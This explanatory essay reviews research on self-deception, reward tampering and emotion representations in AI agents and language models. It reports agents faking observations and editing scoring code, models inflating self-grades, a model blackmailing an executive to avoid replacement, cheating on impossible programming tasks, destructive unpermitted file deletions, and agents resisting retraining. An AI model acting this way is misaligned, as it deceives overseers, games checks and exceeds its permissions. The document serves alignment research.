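Alexander objects that the theory explains why self-deception would be useful but not how the brain does it. Humans have only about 20,000 genes, and he finds it hard to see how evolution could use them to build a special system for distorting beliefs. Reinforcement learning was already present in the brain and could produce self-deception without one. On this view the two accounts are compatible, since evolution may have kept or strengthened a bias that arose by accident.

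*Why Motivated Reasoning?* points out that people also fool themselves when there is nobody to persuade. For example, someone playing a computer game alone at 10 p.m. decides that half an hour less sleep won't matter. People also make excuses when an apology would serve them better. To explain this, the essay proposes that humans have an old planner that pursues quick rewards and a newer one that thinks ahead, and that the old planner has learned to give the new one excuses. A commenter objected that gamblers overrate their lottery tickets without any obvious short-term reward.

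In another commenter's explanation of the late-night game, the player wants both to keep playing and to feel rested tomorrow, so their brain treats "how tired I will be if I stay up" as something it can choose. This resembles the problem with planning as inference. The standard solution that Sergey Levine described rules out this mistake by letting the goal change the probabilities of actions but not of their consequences.

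If von Hippel and Trivers are right about the cause, the AI systems most at risk are those whose training rewards persuading people and penalises detectable lies. If Byrnes is right, a system that never talks to anyone could have the same problem. An overseer examining a system's internals might still find the accurate information in a self-deceiver of the kind von Hippel and Trivers describe, but an agent that avoided the evidence, as in Byrnes's account, may never have acquired it.

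### Habits that correct the bias

Byrnes thinks people overcome motivated reasoning by changing what they find motivating. They can learn to mind being wrong less and take pride in checking. Suppose a designer has a thought in which "my widget will fail" contributes −6 to the valence and "I'm someone who tests my plans" contributes +4. The total is −2, so the designer drops the thought. If the designer learns to mind failure less, so that it contributes only −3, the total becomes +1 and they keep looking.

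People often pick up such habits from experience. Hardly anyone fools themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong. Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable AI to recognise that accurate beliefs are useful and to develop similar habits without help from its designers. A participant in a discussion on *Tim Hua's Shortform* similarly argues that any AI capable enough to be dangerous would notice its overconfidence after a few mistakes and work out how to correct it.

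Evidence from people is less encouraging. According to *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, intelligence and expertise usually don't reduce the bias, because they also make people better at justifying their conclusions. In *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, people who had seen the answers to one test overestimated how well they would do on later ones. Those most prone to self-deception overestimated their scores on the next two tests and predicted accurately only on the one after that.

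In reply to Byrnes's post, Carl Shulman proposed rewarding accuracy directly. Designers could train agents to do well in forecasting tournaments and prediction markets. They could also build classifiers that recognise the habits of reasoning behind good forecasts, and require an AI to reason in ways the classifiers rate highly. Such an AI would find it harder to believe or argue for something false, even under pressure to do so. Byrnes liked rewarding forecasts, but wouldn't want accuracy to be an AI's only motive. He considers wishful thinking a less critical problem than giving AI the right goals, but warns that it might still lead an AI with good goals to cause a catastrophe by accident.

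AI systems can learn to forecast. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes systems that usually consist of a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides it through the task. The developers of one had beaten the stock market by 25% and two prediction markets by similar margins. But these systems differ from the agents Shulman described, whose main drive would be accuracy.

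### Errors that cost the agent nothing

Experience teaches people to be honest with themselves about whether they need an umbrella, but not about politics, where a false belief rarely harms its holder directly. Byrnes makes this point himself, and in his reply to Shulman he adds that people can invent things and found companies while being confidently wrong about religion or politics.

An AI's habits could have the same gap. In the earlier example, suppose the harm of 100 falls on someone else and never affects the agent's reward. Looking still lowers that reward by 0.5 on average but no longer prevents any loss to the agent, so the agent won't learn from reward to look, however patient it is. It might still develop excellent habits wherever its own reward is at stake. An AI that writes software would learn to doubt its code if failed tests reduced its reward, but it might never learn to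 question whether its advice will harm a user a year from now. Overseers most need the AI's beliefs to be accurate on matters like these, because they often can't check them themselves.

Overseers can supply some of the missing penalty. Suppose they audit a random 10% of cases and impose a penalty of 100 for each missed threat they find. When there is a threat, the agent now faces an average penalty of 10 if it doesn't look and 5 in distress if it does. But with a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the penalty has to arrive within six steps to change the agent's choice. If the overseers audited fewer than 5% of cases, even an immediate penalty of 100 would be too small on average to make the agent look.

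Audits also work only where the overseers can find out the truth. Shulman's classifiers could be used even where they can't, because the classifiers would judge how an AI reasons, not whether its conclusion is correct. But they would work only if good habits from forecasting carry over to questions that nobody can settle. One such question is whether the AI's own plans are safe, and there it may have more reason to be biased.

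A designer could also write a search for flaws into the program that runs the AI, so that the search happens whether or not the AI finds it motivating. But the AI might still give up after the equivalent of three minutes. A safer design would give the search to a separate system that is rewarded for finding flaws, as a red team is.

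## Agents that can tamper with their own observations and beliefs

In Byrnes's account, people protect a belief by choosing where to look, but they still see what is there. An agent that can alter its own sensors has a more direct way to see what it wants to see. It might also be able to alter its reward function or its beliefs. Tampering means changing any of these so that things look better than they are.

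### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a device called a delusion box, which sits between the world and an agent's senses. At every step, the agent can give the box a program that turns signals from the world into the agent's observations. At first, the box passes the signals through unchanged.

They asked what four idealised agents would do with such a box. The agents have unlimited computing power and differ only in what they try to maximise.

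| Agent | What it maximises | How it uses the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward signal, which is part of its observations | Replaces the signal with the highest possible reward |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal quickly, as judged from its observations | Shows itself the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Shows itself something easy to predict |
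| Knowledge-seeking | How many possible worlds its observations rule out | Mostly leaves it alone |

The reward-seeking agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let *p* be the probability that it does, and *r* the average reward the agent expects without using it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least *p*. Not using it is worth at most *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*), because the agent could at best earn the full reward of 1 in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once

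p > 1/(2 − r)

If the reward-seeking agent expects an average reward of 0.5, it will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. The goal-seeking agent may need to be much less sure. It halves the value of its goal for every step of delay, so if faking success takes one step and real success takes five, it will use the box whenever it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1 in 16.

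The knowledge-seeking agent learns most from observations it could not predict, and the box can't provide any. The agent wrote the box's program, so the output can't contain more information than the world's original signal. Using the box all the time would cut the agent off from the world, which is all it seeks to learn about.

An agent can use the delusion box without forming a false belief. The reward-seeking agent can change its reward signal, leave the rest of its observations accurate, and remember what it did. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations, so they can no longer see the world. Using the box is self-deception, even in the weak sense, only if the agent also comes to believe what the box shows it.

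Ring and Orseau then allowed the world to change the agent's code. A reward-seeking agent that already gives itself the highest reward can lose that reward only if something changes its code. They argue that, in a simple case, it would behave exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. It would then have a reason to resist anyone who tried to repair it.

They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. Their results are mostly informal arguments about ideal agents, and the argument about the knowledge-seeking agent assumes it already knows how its world works. A knowledge-seeking agent also has no reason to do a useful task unless the task teaches it something.

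### When one part of an agent fools another

*Subsystem Alignment* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) sket​ched an agent with two parts. The epistemic subsystem tries to form accurate beliefs, and the instrumental subsystem pursues the agent's goals, using those beliefs to track its progress. If the instrumental subsystem becomes too capable compared with the epistemic one, it may find that fooling the epistemic subsystem is easier than achieving the goal.

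Demski and Garrabrant admit that treating the two parts as separate agents with their own goals is not very realistic. But they think conflicts between parts are hard to avoid, especially when designers didn't build the parts on purpose. In the version on the blog of MIRI, an AI alignment research institute, they conclude that a design should not rely on its parts being similarly powerful.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah raised two objections in the comments. The first is that a subsystem need not pursue its goal without limit. When Shah writes a post, he tries to make it good, but he doesn't recheck every word or look for strange new ways to improve it. A subsystem that has limited time or actions, or that uses only familiar strategies, might never look for a way to fool the rest of the agent.

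Shah's second objection is that the epistemic subsystem in the sketch doesn't observe the agent's actions, even though observing them would be the easiest way to detect this kind of trick. Suppose the subsystem normally treats seeing a diamond as 9:1 evidence that a diamond is there. If it observes the agent taping a picture of a diamond to the camera, it should expect to see a diamond whether or not one is there. Seeing a diamond then has a likelihood ratio of 1:1 and should not change the belief. This defence requires the epistemic subsystem to correctly predict what each action does to the camera.

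Another reader asked how an epistemic subsystem could be too strong. Garrabrant described an extreme case, which he considers unrealistic, in which the subsystem slightly distorts its beliefs to gain more control over the agent, then uses that control to destroy anything surprising so that the world becomes easier to predict. A commenter gave the more ordinary example of a self-driving car that isn't sure how badly it would injure a pedestrian at 35 miles an hour. The car should not hit one to find out, which is also a good reason not to make knowledge an AI system's only goal.

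### Fake diamonds on the camera

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues studied the problem in a game called "rocks and diamonds". An agent moves around a grid and pushes objects by walking into them. Its designers want it to push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area.

In the version with tampering, the agent sees only four tiles at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. Each visit to one special tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, and each visit to another adds a fake rock. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to pictures taped to the camera lens, which stay in view wherever the agent goes. The view has room for four fakes, and trying to add a fifth removes them all.

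The agent gets the most reward by covering its view with four fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. Suppose every diamond it sees there gives a reward of 1 per step, delivering the only real diamond takes two steps, and adding four fakes and reaching the goal takes eight. Over 20 steps, delivering the real diamond earns 18 and tampering earns 48. In a game of fewer than 10 steps, delivering the real diamond earns more, so a short test might not reveal the problem.

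Everitt and colleagues call this tampering with the input to the reward function. The formula that counts diamonds stays the same, but its input no longer shows what is in the goal area. They distinguish this from tampering with the reward function itself, which is possible in another version of the game. There, the agent can change whether rocks and diamonds earn or lose points, and a standard agent makes both earn points and collects both.

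An agent tampers with its observations when it makes them relate to the world in a way its designers did not intend. A robot changes what its camera shows whenever it turns its head, but this is ordinary behaviour. Holding a photograph in front of the camera can count as tampering, even though the camera still works perfectly.

### Tracing the incentive

A causal influence diagram shows what an agent can affect and why it might want to. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it tries to maximise, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

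An agent has an instrumental goal to cause something if it is able to cause it and doing so would increase its reward. In the diagram, that requires a chain of arrows from a decision, through the thing in question, to a reward. The gridworld has two such chains:

- action → position of the real diamond → observation → reward
- action → pictures on the camera → observation → reward

The designers want the agent to use the first chain, but a standard agent will use whichever yields more reward. A chain shows only that an incentive is possible, because one thing may be able to affect another without doing so in practice, but the absence of a chain rules the incentive out. Everitt and colleagues use the diagrams mainly to find designs that lack the second kind of chain.

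Another rule is that if something affects reward only through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. For example, someone may clean their glasses only to see better.

Tampering is less attractive when the agent and the reward function share the same observations, because the diagram then has another chain, from the observation to the agent's next action and on to later reward. Four fake diamonds cover the agent's whole view, so it can no longer see where it is going. If the reward function had its own camera, the agent could cover that one and still see through its own. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent can similarly fake its reward and leave its other observations alone.

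Sharing observations between the agent and the reward function reduces the incentive to tamper but doesn't remove it. In the gridworld, they share observations, yet tampering still earns the most reward because the agent can remember the way to the goal area and needs to observe little once it gets there.

### Rewarding beliefs instead of observations

One remedy is to base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations, which would include the agent's visits to the special tiles. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, such a reward function can always prevent this kind of tampering by rewarding only an agent that follows that policy. In the gridworld, it would reward only an agent that moves up once, moves right once and stops. But a designer who already knew the right moves could program them directly, without a reward function.

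In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed a more practical remedy, basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that plans ahead usually keeps a belief state, a summary of everything in its history that helps it predict what comes next. It might be a list of probabilities or the internal activity of a neural network. The reward function takes this summary as its input instead of the camera image. Observations still matter because they keep the beliefs accurate.

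If the agent pushes the real diamond into the goal area, it expects to see one diamond there and believe it is real. If it adds four fakes instead, it expects to see four diamonds and believe none are real, because it will remember adding them. A reward based on what the agent sees is 1 for the first plan and 4 for the second, while a reward based on what it believes is 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

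The agent still has to learn that the fake diamonds are fake. It can do this in the gridworld because its view starts out clear and it can clear the view again later. If a model is trained to predict what the camera will show, keeping track of the real diamond improves its predictions. It would not if a fake could never be removed and nothing the agent later saw depended on the real diamond.

### Agents that can change their own model

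If an agent's reward depends on its beliefs, the agent may have a reason to change how it forms them. Everitt and colleagues call the part of the agent that forms beliefs its predictive model. Further training can change this model, and the agent's own actions might too.

A change to how an agent stores its beliefs can corrupt its reward even when no tampering is intended. Suppose the agent stores its belief as two numbers, first the probability that the diamond is in the goal area and then the probability that it isn't. If an update reverses their order, a reward function that still reads the first number now rewards the agent for keeping the diamond out.

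What the agent does about future changes to its model depends on how it plans. One design takes them into account. It judges every plan by its current model, but knows that a different model may choose its later actions. The diagram then contains a chain:

action now → later model → later action → belief, as the current model would form it → reward

The agent may therefore want to preserve its current model so that its later actions serve its current objective. It could also accept a new model if it could change the reward function to match. Either could be a problem for an overseer. If the current model contains a bias, the agent may resist the retraining that would remove it, entrenching the error without wanting the false belief to be true.

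The other design ignores the changes and plans each step as if its current model would choose all its later actions, even if that turns out to be wrong. The diagram for this agent has no chain from its action through a later model to its reward, so the agent has no instrumental goal to influence the model. It won't resist retraining, but it also has no reason to protect the model from accidental damage.

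These results depend on several assumptions:

- The reward function can correctly tell from the belief state whether the agent has done the task.
- The agent's observations and actions contain enough information to show progress on the task, and the belief state represents it.
- The reward function stays fixed. If the agent can change it, the designers need a separate remedy, such as having the agent judge its plans by its current reward function.
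- The predictive model is private, meaning that the model and the beliefs it produces affect the world only through the agent's actions.
- The agent that ignores changes also assumes that its later selves won't treat a changed model as information about the world.
- Time comes in separate steps, actions and observations are clearly defined, and the agent learns a single fixed task while it is in use.

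The first assumption matters most, because if the reward function treats "I see four diamonds" as "four diamonds are in the goal area", the agent again has an incentive to tamper. More generally, an agent could look for belief states that the reward function misinterprets. Everitt and colleagues point out that if an agent has no reason to tamper with its model, the relationship between the world and its belief states stays stable, so a reward function could in principle learn to interpret them. This may be hard in practice, because a neural network's belief state may consist of thousands of unlabelled numbers.

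The model also has to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts this requirement but argues that an agent with an inaccurate model will fail in simpler ways first. For example, it may shoot itself with a pistol it mistakes for a hair dryer. But a model can be accurate enough to avoid such failures and still be biased about one question, such as whether the agent's plan is working.

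### What an internal state would change

Everitt and colleagues model agents without mood or arousal, and they leave for future work any goals that arise from an agent's intrinsic objectives. What follows is therefore an inference from their model, not one of their results.

Suppose an internal state variable *m* affects how observations become beliefs, and the agent can influence *m*. The diagram then gains another chain:

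action → *m* → belief → reward

The agent can now increase its reward by improving its own mood, without touching the camera, the reward function or the diamond. Suppose its reward is the probability it gives to the diamond being in the goal area, and its evidence is evenly balanced. In a neutral mood, it gives a probability of 50%. If a good mood changes its weights to 1.2 for favorable evidence and 0.8 for unfavorable evidence, that probability could rise to almost 99%, as in the earlier example, nearly doubling its reward.

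Whether the design that ignores changes prevents this depends on whether the designer treats *m* as part of the predictive model or as a quantity the model predicts, like the charge in a battery. If *m* is part of the model, the agent judges its plans as if its current mood would last, so it has no incentive to change that mood. If the model predicts *m*, the agent foresees that cheering itself up will raise both its later beliefs and its reward. It then has an incentive to do so even if it ignores every future change to its model, because its mood can change while the model stays the same.

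If *m* is part of its model, the agent that takes changes into account may want to preserve its current mood along with the rest of the model. An anxious agent might then resist calming down, because a calmer version would act on different beliefs.

Mood could also violate the privacy assumption. Arousal that speeds up an agent's heart affects its body without the agent choosing an action, and a mood that shows in the agent's tone may affect how people respond. The agent might then try to change its mood to produce these effects. Mood would also make the reward function harder to design, because a 99% belief could reflect strong evidence in a neutral mood but balanced evidence in a good one.

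One possible fix is to correct the agent's beliefs for the effect of *m* and base the reward on the corrected beliefs, much as an overseer could correct the values of Eldar and Niv's learner for its mood. Preventing the agent from influencing *m* instead would be difficult, because a mood that responds to events will also respond to events the agent causes.

An agent that changed its mood to make itself believe something would come closer to intentional self-deception than any of the earlier cases. Like the official who plants false records and expects to forget, it would have the accurate estimate when it chose to act. If it kept that estimate somewhere afterwards, this would be self-deception in the strong sense. An agent that merely learned to repeat whatever improved its mood might end up with the same false belief without planning to.

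### A button that satisfies every need

The experiment closest to this inference gave artificial agents internal needs and a way to reset them. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents earned reward for finishing and for satisfying three needs: seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need ran from 0 to 1 and grew over time. An agent's total drive was the sum of its squared needs, and the agent earned reward whenever this total fell.

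Each need starts at 0.5, so the drive starts at 0.75. Over an episode, the rewards for satisfying needs add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so the total can't exceed 0.75 however the agent behaves. Designers often assume that a reward with such a limit is safe, since an agent can't gain much by exploiting it.

Metoyer then added a button that reset all three needs to zero. Training produced an agent that solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without the button, but in 2 of 80 with it. On a second task, all 20 runs succeeded without the button and none of 20 did with it.

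The agents gave up on the task even though they could have earned more by completing it. The best strategies were to press the button once or twice and also reach the goal, for a total discounted reward of at least 1.46. The trained agents earned about 0.7. Everitt and colleagues' diagrams show what would benefit an agent, but these agents did not learn the behavior that would have benefited them most. A diagram can therefore identify a route to tampering without predicting how much harm that route will do during training.

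Metoyer also cautions against saying that the agents learned to press the button. Their behaviour stayed close to random, and they pressed it on 6% to 27% of steps, compared with 14% for an agent choosing at random. It is safer to conclude that the button stopped them from learning the task. In one set-up, a penalty of 0.1 per press restored success in all 20 runs, but a penalty of 0.01 resulted in only 3 successes.

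In Metoyer's follow-up, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), a computer search chose the needs by testing which ones helped agents learn. Adding the button still cut the average success rate over training from 83% to 14%. The search had never included the button, so it could not favour needs that would withstand it.

The button changed the needs used by the reward function, but not how the agents interpreted what they saw. The experiments therefore support the worry that agents will misuse an internal state they can influence, but they don't test whether an agent's mood affects its beliefs.

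### Language models and their own grades

"Wireheading" means tampering with one's own reward, and is named after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their brains. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small language models on tasks in which the model answered and then graded its own answer from 0 to 1. In one condition the grade was the reward, while in another the model still graded itself but its reward depended on an outside measure of quality.

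The models' grades for their own summaries exceeded the measured quality by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by about 0.55 when it didn't count, so much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. Even with the grade as the reward, the gap was only about 0.20 for judging whether film reviews were positive, a task with a clearer right answer.

Here the incentive was obvious, since a grade of 1 always earned more reward than an honest grade for imperfect work. One of the two models mostly abandoned the tasks, while the other still got 75% of its arithmetic right but also inflated its grades. The grades are only what the models reported, so the experiment can't show whether they came to believe that their summaries were good.

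Agents that write software can sometimes edit the program that scores them. In *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026), agents built on two openly available models had to improve a machine-learning system's score. Nobody told them to cheat, but they tried to change the scoring code in about 50% of runs. They never tried to train on the hidden test data. When the researchers calculated the score with a protected copy of the code, no attempt succeeded, but the typical run took 25% to 31% longer.

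That 50% probably doesn't measure deliberate cheating. Atinafu and Cohen counted any edit to the scoring program as an attempt, and a weak model might make one by mistake. Both models also had the same 50% rate, and each ran equally often in two set-ups, so a single set-up may have produced all the attempts.

More capable models have tampered too. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes a test by the evaluation group METR in which a model replaced the program that judged its work with one that accepted everything. Such cases show that models can tamper, but not how often they do. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. Two covered reward hacking, which means getting reward in ways the designers didn't intend and includes tampering. In one finding, models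 that had learned simpler tricks went on to tamper with their reward directly, but the rates were low, and nobody had confirmed that the behaviour emerges under natural conditions. The review rated the evidence "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence rather than the probability of the behaviour.

Even a low rate of tampering could matter for agents that improve themselves. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that such agents keep their changes to the software around them, so tampering in one round carries over into the next and can build up. If an agent weakens a check once, every later version may only have to pass the weaker check.

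## Emotion representations in language models, and affect modules built around them

The tampering experiments recorded how language models cheated, but not what was happening inside them. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have looked for internal causes, and one candidate resembles an emotion. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to concepts such as "calm" and "desperate". Strengthening or weakening these patterns changes how the model behaves. The researchers say the model has "functional emotions", meaning it acts in some ways like a person under the influence of an emotion, and they stress that this doesn't imply it feels anything.

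It matters to an overseer whether such a pattern changes how the model perceives its situation or only how it acts. A model that cheats after judging a task correctly may still give an accurate account of the task, but if something like desperation makes it overlook the honest solutions, its account will be wrong too.

### How the researchers found the vectors

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model represents the token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. An emotion vector is a direction in that space.

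Sofroniew and colleagues started with 171 words for emotions. For each one, they had the model write 1,200 short stories, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character experiences the emotion. They fed the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Then they calculated

vector for an emotion = average for its stories − average across all the emotions

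The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common. The researchers also removed the main directions along which the model's activations vary in emotionally neutral text.

They measured how far the model's activations point along the vectors. They also tested what a vector causes by adding it to the activations while the model was running, a method called steering.

A vector found this way might respond only to emotional language. To check, the researchers gave the model the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" with different doses. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply, and the "calm" vector became less active. Only the number changed, so the vectors must reflect what the dose means.

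The main dimension along which the vectors differ also correlates with people's ratings of valence (0.81, for the 45 emotions with such ratings), and the next correlates with arousal (0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since the meanings of the emotion words alone might produce the same arrangement. A separate study, *Do LLMs “Feel”?*, looked for the parts of a model that produce emotional expression. It used only input texts without emotion words, so any difference in activity had to come from the emotion the model was expressing, not from the text it was reading.

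### What steering does to preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between every pair of 64 activities, presenting each pair in both orders. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. The model tended to prefer activities that made the "blissful" vector more active as it read about them (correlation 0.71) and to reject those that made the "hostile" vector more active (−0.74).

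The researchers then steered the model while it read the descriptions of half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over another half the time, it would now choose it 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, those that correlated most strongly with the model's preferences also shifted them most when used for steering (correlation 0.85).

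Each vector was large, at half the average size of the model's own activations, so the experiment shows that the vectors can shift preferences, but not how much they do so in ordinary use. The shift was also small compared with the gaps between activities. Even with 212 extra points, helping to commit fraud would still rank far below formatting tables.

Steering here resembles mood in Eldar and Niv's model, because it changes how good something seems. But a preference can also change for other reasons. Someone who starts to find a job attractive may value the same work more highly, or may have formed a false idea of what the work involves. The ratings don't show which kind of change steering caused.

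Later tests did not find a consistent link between preference and valence. They appear in a system card (a document describing a model and its developer's tests) that Anthropic published in April 2026 for a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Four Claude models chose among 3,600 tasks. All four tended to prefer tasks associated with higher arousal (correlations of 0.35 to 0.43), but the correlation between preference and valence ranged from −0.14 to 0.22. For Claude Opus 4.6, "enraged" was among the three emotions most strongly linked to preference. Anthropic's explanation is that many of the preferred tasks involve hard problems or people in difficulty. The tests also measured activity just before the model's reply, while Sofroniew and colleagues measured it as the model read each option, so the newer measurements may partly reflect the tone of the coming answer.

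When the researchers asked Mythos Preview which task seemed most helpful, its choices correlated most strongly with the "desperate" vector (0.48). This may be reasonable, because a desperate person often needs help more than others do, and in that case the vector carries information that the model should use.

### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

Anthropic's research summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a test in which the model works as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed someone in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Steering with "desperate" raised the rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it.

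These results come from an early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the released model rarely blackmails. Other vectors had less predictable effects. Adding a moderate amount of the "anger" vector increased blackmail, but adding a large amount led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Weakening the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail.

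The researchers also gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. In one, it had to sum lists of numbers faster than any correct method allowed. The "desperate" vector was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure, and spiked when the model began considering cheating. The model had noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, which allowed a shortcut that would fail on other lists. Once the shortcut passed the tests, the vector's activity fell. Steering with "desperate" increased cheating on such tasks, and steering with "calm" reduced it. Anthropic doesn't attach the caveat about an unreleased snapshot to these results.

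When the researchers weakened the "calm" vector, the model's reasoning became visibly agitated, with outbursts in capital letters. When they strengthened the "desperate" vector, cheating rose just as much, but the reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical. In those cases, an overseer reading the reasoning would have seen no sign of the state that made cheating more likely. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the vectors also influence sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

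### A different situation or a different response

The order of processing across the model's layers gives some clues about whether the vectors affect perception. Sofroniew and colleagues describe "sensory" representations in the early-middle layers, which reflect the emotional content of the current phrase, and "action" representations in the middle-late layers, which reflect the emotion relevant to what the model will write next.

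In one test, a user says that things in their marriage have been either "really hard" or "really good", then describes an anniversary party in identical words. As the model reads about the party, its early layers hardly differ between the two versions, but its late layers do. The "happy" vector is also much more active before the reply when things have been good. The emotional context therefore changes how the model processes the same text. This isn't necessarily a bias, because a party means something different to a couple in trouble, and a good adviser would take that into account. A test for bias would need an irrelevant emotional context, like the wheel of fortune in Eldar and Niv's experiment.

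Another test compares users who say they feel great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol. With the larger dose, the "terrified" vector is more active in the late layers while the model is processing the user's cheerful message. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret this as the model's assessment of the situation, since the user expresses no fear. So even in the late layers, the vectors can be part of the model's representation of the world. But the test only shows that the situation changes the vector, and perceptual bias would require the vector to change how the model represents the situation.

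Steering could have had that effect, but the experiments measured only choices and actions. In the programming example, the model seems to have understood its situation, since it had worked out why the shortcut would pass. In the blackmail test, however, with "calm" strongly suppressed, the model wrote "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH", which misdescribes its options because it could also have done nothing or objected openly. But this may show a change in style more than in belief.

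A direct test would steer the model and ask it for probabilities. Suppose an unsteered model puts the chance of serious harm at 10%, 50% and 90% for three doses of a drug, starting from even odds before it reads the dose. Steering with "calm" could affect its estimates in several ways:

| Effect of steering | Low dose | Middle dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Divides the prior odds by three | 4% | 25% | 75% |
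| Halves the weight of the evidence | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Changes only the advice | 10% | 50% | 90% |

A test with only the high dose couldn't distinguish a change in the prior from a change in the weight of the evidence, because both lower the estimate to 75%. The estimates are also self-reports, so steering could change the number without changing the underlying assessment. To check, researchers could train a separate probe on the unsteered model to detect danger and see whether its readings change under steering.

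### A mood with nowhere to stay

Eldar and Niv's learner carries its mood from one round to the next, but Sofroniew and colleagues found no such persistent state for the assistant in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its emotion vectors are mostly local, meaning they represent whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point. When the model writes a story, they represent the character's emotions, and they may return to representing the assistant's when the story ends.

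But a language model can retrieve information from earlier tokens through a process called attention. It scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and draws information, including any emotional content, from those that score highest. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that this lets the model track an emotional state without keeping it constantly active.

A state retrieved through attention behaves differently from an ordinary mood, which fades steadily. If a mood is a running average that moves a tenth of the way toward each new event, an event from 50 steps ago keeps only about 0.5% of its original weight. With attention, a user's threat can have little or no weight for thousands of words and then great weight as soon as it becomes relevant.

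This can count as an internal state variable, because the same emotional content can recur and affect the model's processing each time. However, the lasting record is the text. Without steering, the same text produces essentially the same activations, so removing the emotional passages would also remove the state. An overseer can read and edit the text, as with the list of past choices that biased Claude v1.3 on the slot-machine task, but reading it won't show how strongly the model responds to it. A new conversation starts without the state unless the agent has saved notes from the old one.

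A model's output becomes part of its input, so its own words can sustain an emotional state. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes two older models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, that responded to repeated criticism with ordinary apologies at first, then expressed more distress with each further complaint. Mythos Preview and other recent models tend not to do this. The difference suggests that training can weaken this feedback loop, although the comparison relies on expressed emotion in simulated conversations.

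Some emotional content fades quickly. When researchers reworded questions about Mythos Preview's own circumstances to sound more positive, the model's measured valence rose while it read one such question but not at the start of its reply. In other cases, the state lasts as long as its cause. During training, the model occasionally tried to write one word and repeatedly produced another. Activation of vectors such as "stubborn" and "outraged" rose at the first mistake, stayed high while the problem continued, and returned to normal when the model recovered.

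Training can also shift how active the vectors usually are. According to Anthropic, the later stages of Sonnet 4.5's training made the "gloomy" and "reflective" vectors more active and the "enthusiastic" vector less active. An overseer could allow for a constant shift like this more easily than for a state that changes during a conversation.

### Whether calmer models are safer

The system card for Mythos Preview describes experiments in which relaxed states made the model more dangerous, although the blackmail and programming results suggest that a calmer model is safer.

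Anthropic studied an earlier version of Mythos Preview that more often took destructive, hard-to-reverse actions without permission while working on software, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete. The researchers collected records of such cases, cut each one off just before the destructive step, and had the model continue from there many times. Steering with "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model take more destructive actions and pause to think less often. Steering with "frustration" or "paranoia" had the opposite effect.

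The same pattern appeared without steering. On average, positive emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than before similar points where the model paused to think. Anthropic calls the results "somewhat unexpected" and suggests that positive emotion pushes the model to act immediately, while negative emotion makes it stop and consider the risks.

The same system card also describes negative emotions preceding bad behaviour. In one example, the model had to prove an inequality that couldn't be proved. The "desperate" vector rose as its attempts failed, and fell when it settled for a trivial case with the variables set to zero. Anthropic also saw "desperate" and similar vectors rise before some instances of reward hacking, as it had with Sonnet 4.5.

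| Model and test | Change in the model's state | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased Sonnet 4.5 snapshot, blackmail | More desperate | More blackmail |
| | Calmer | Less blackmail |
| | Less nervous | More blackmail |
| Sonnet 4.5, impossible programming tasks | More desperate | More cheating |
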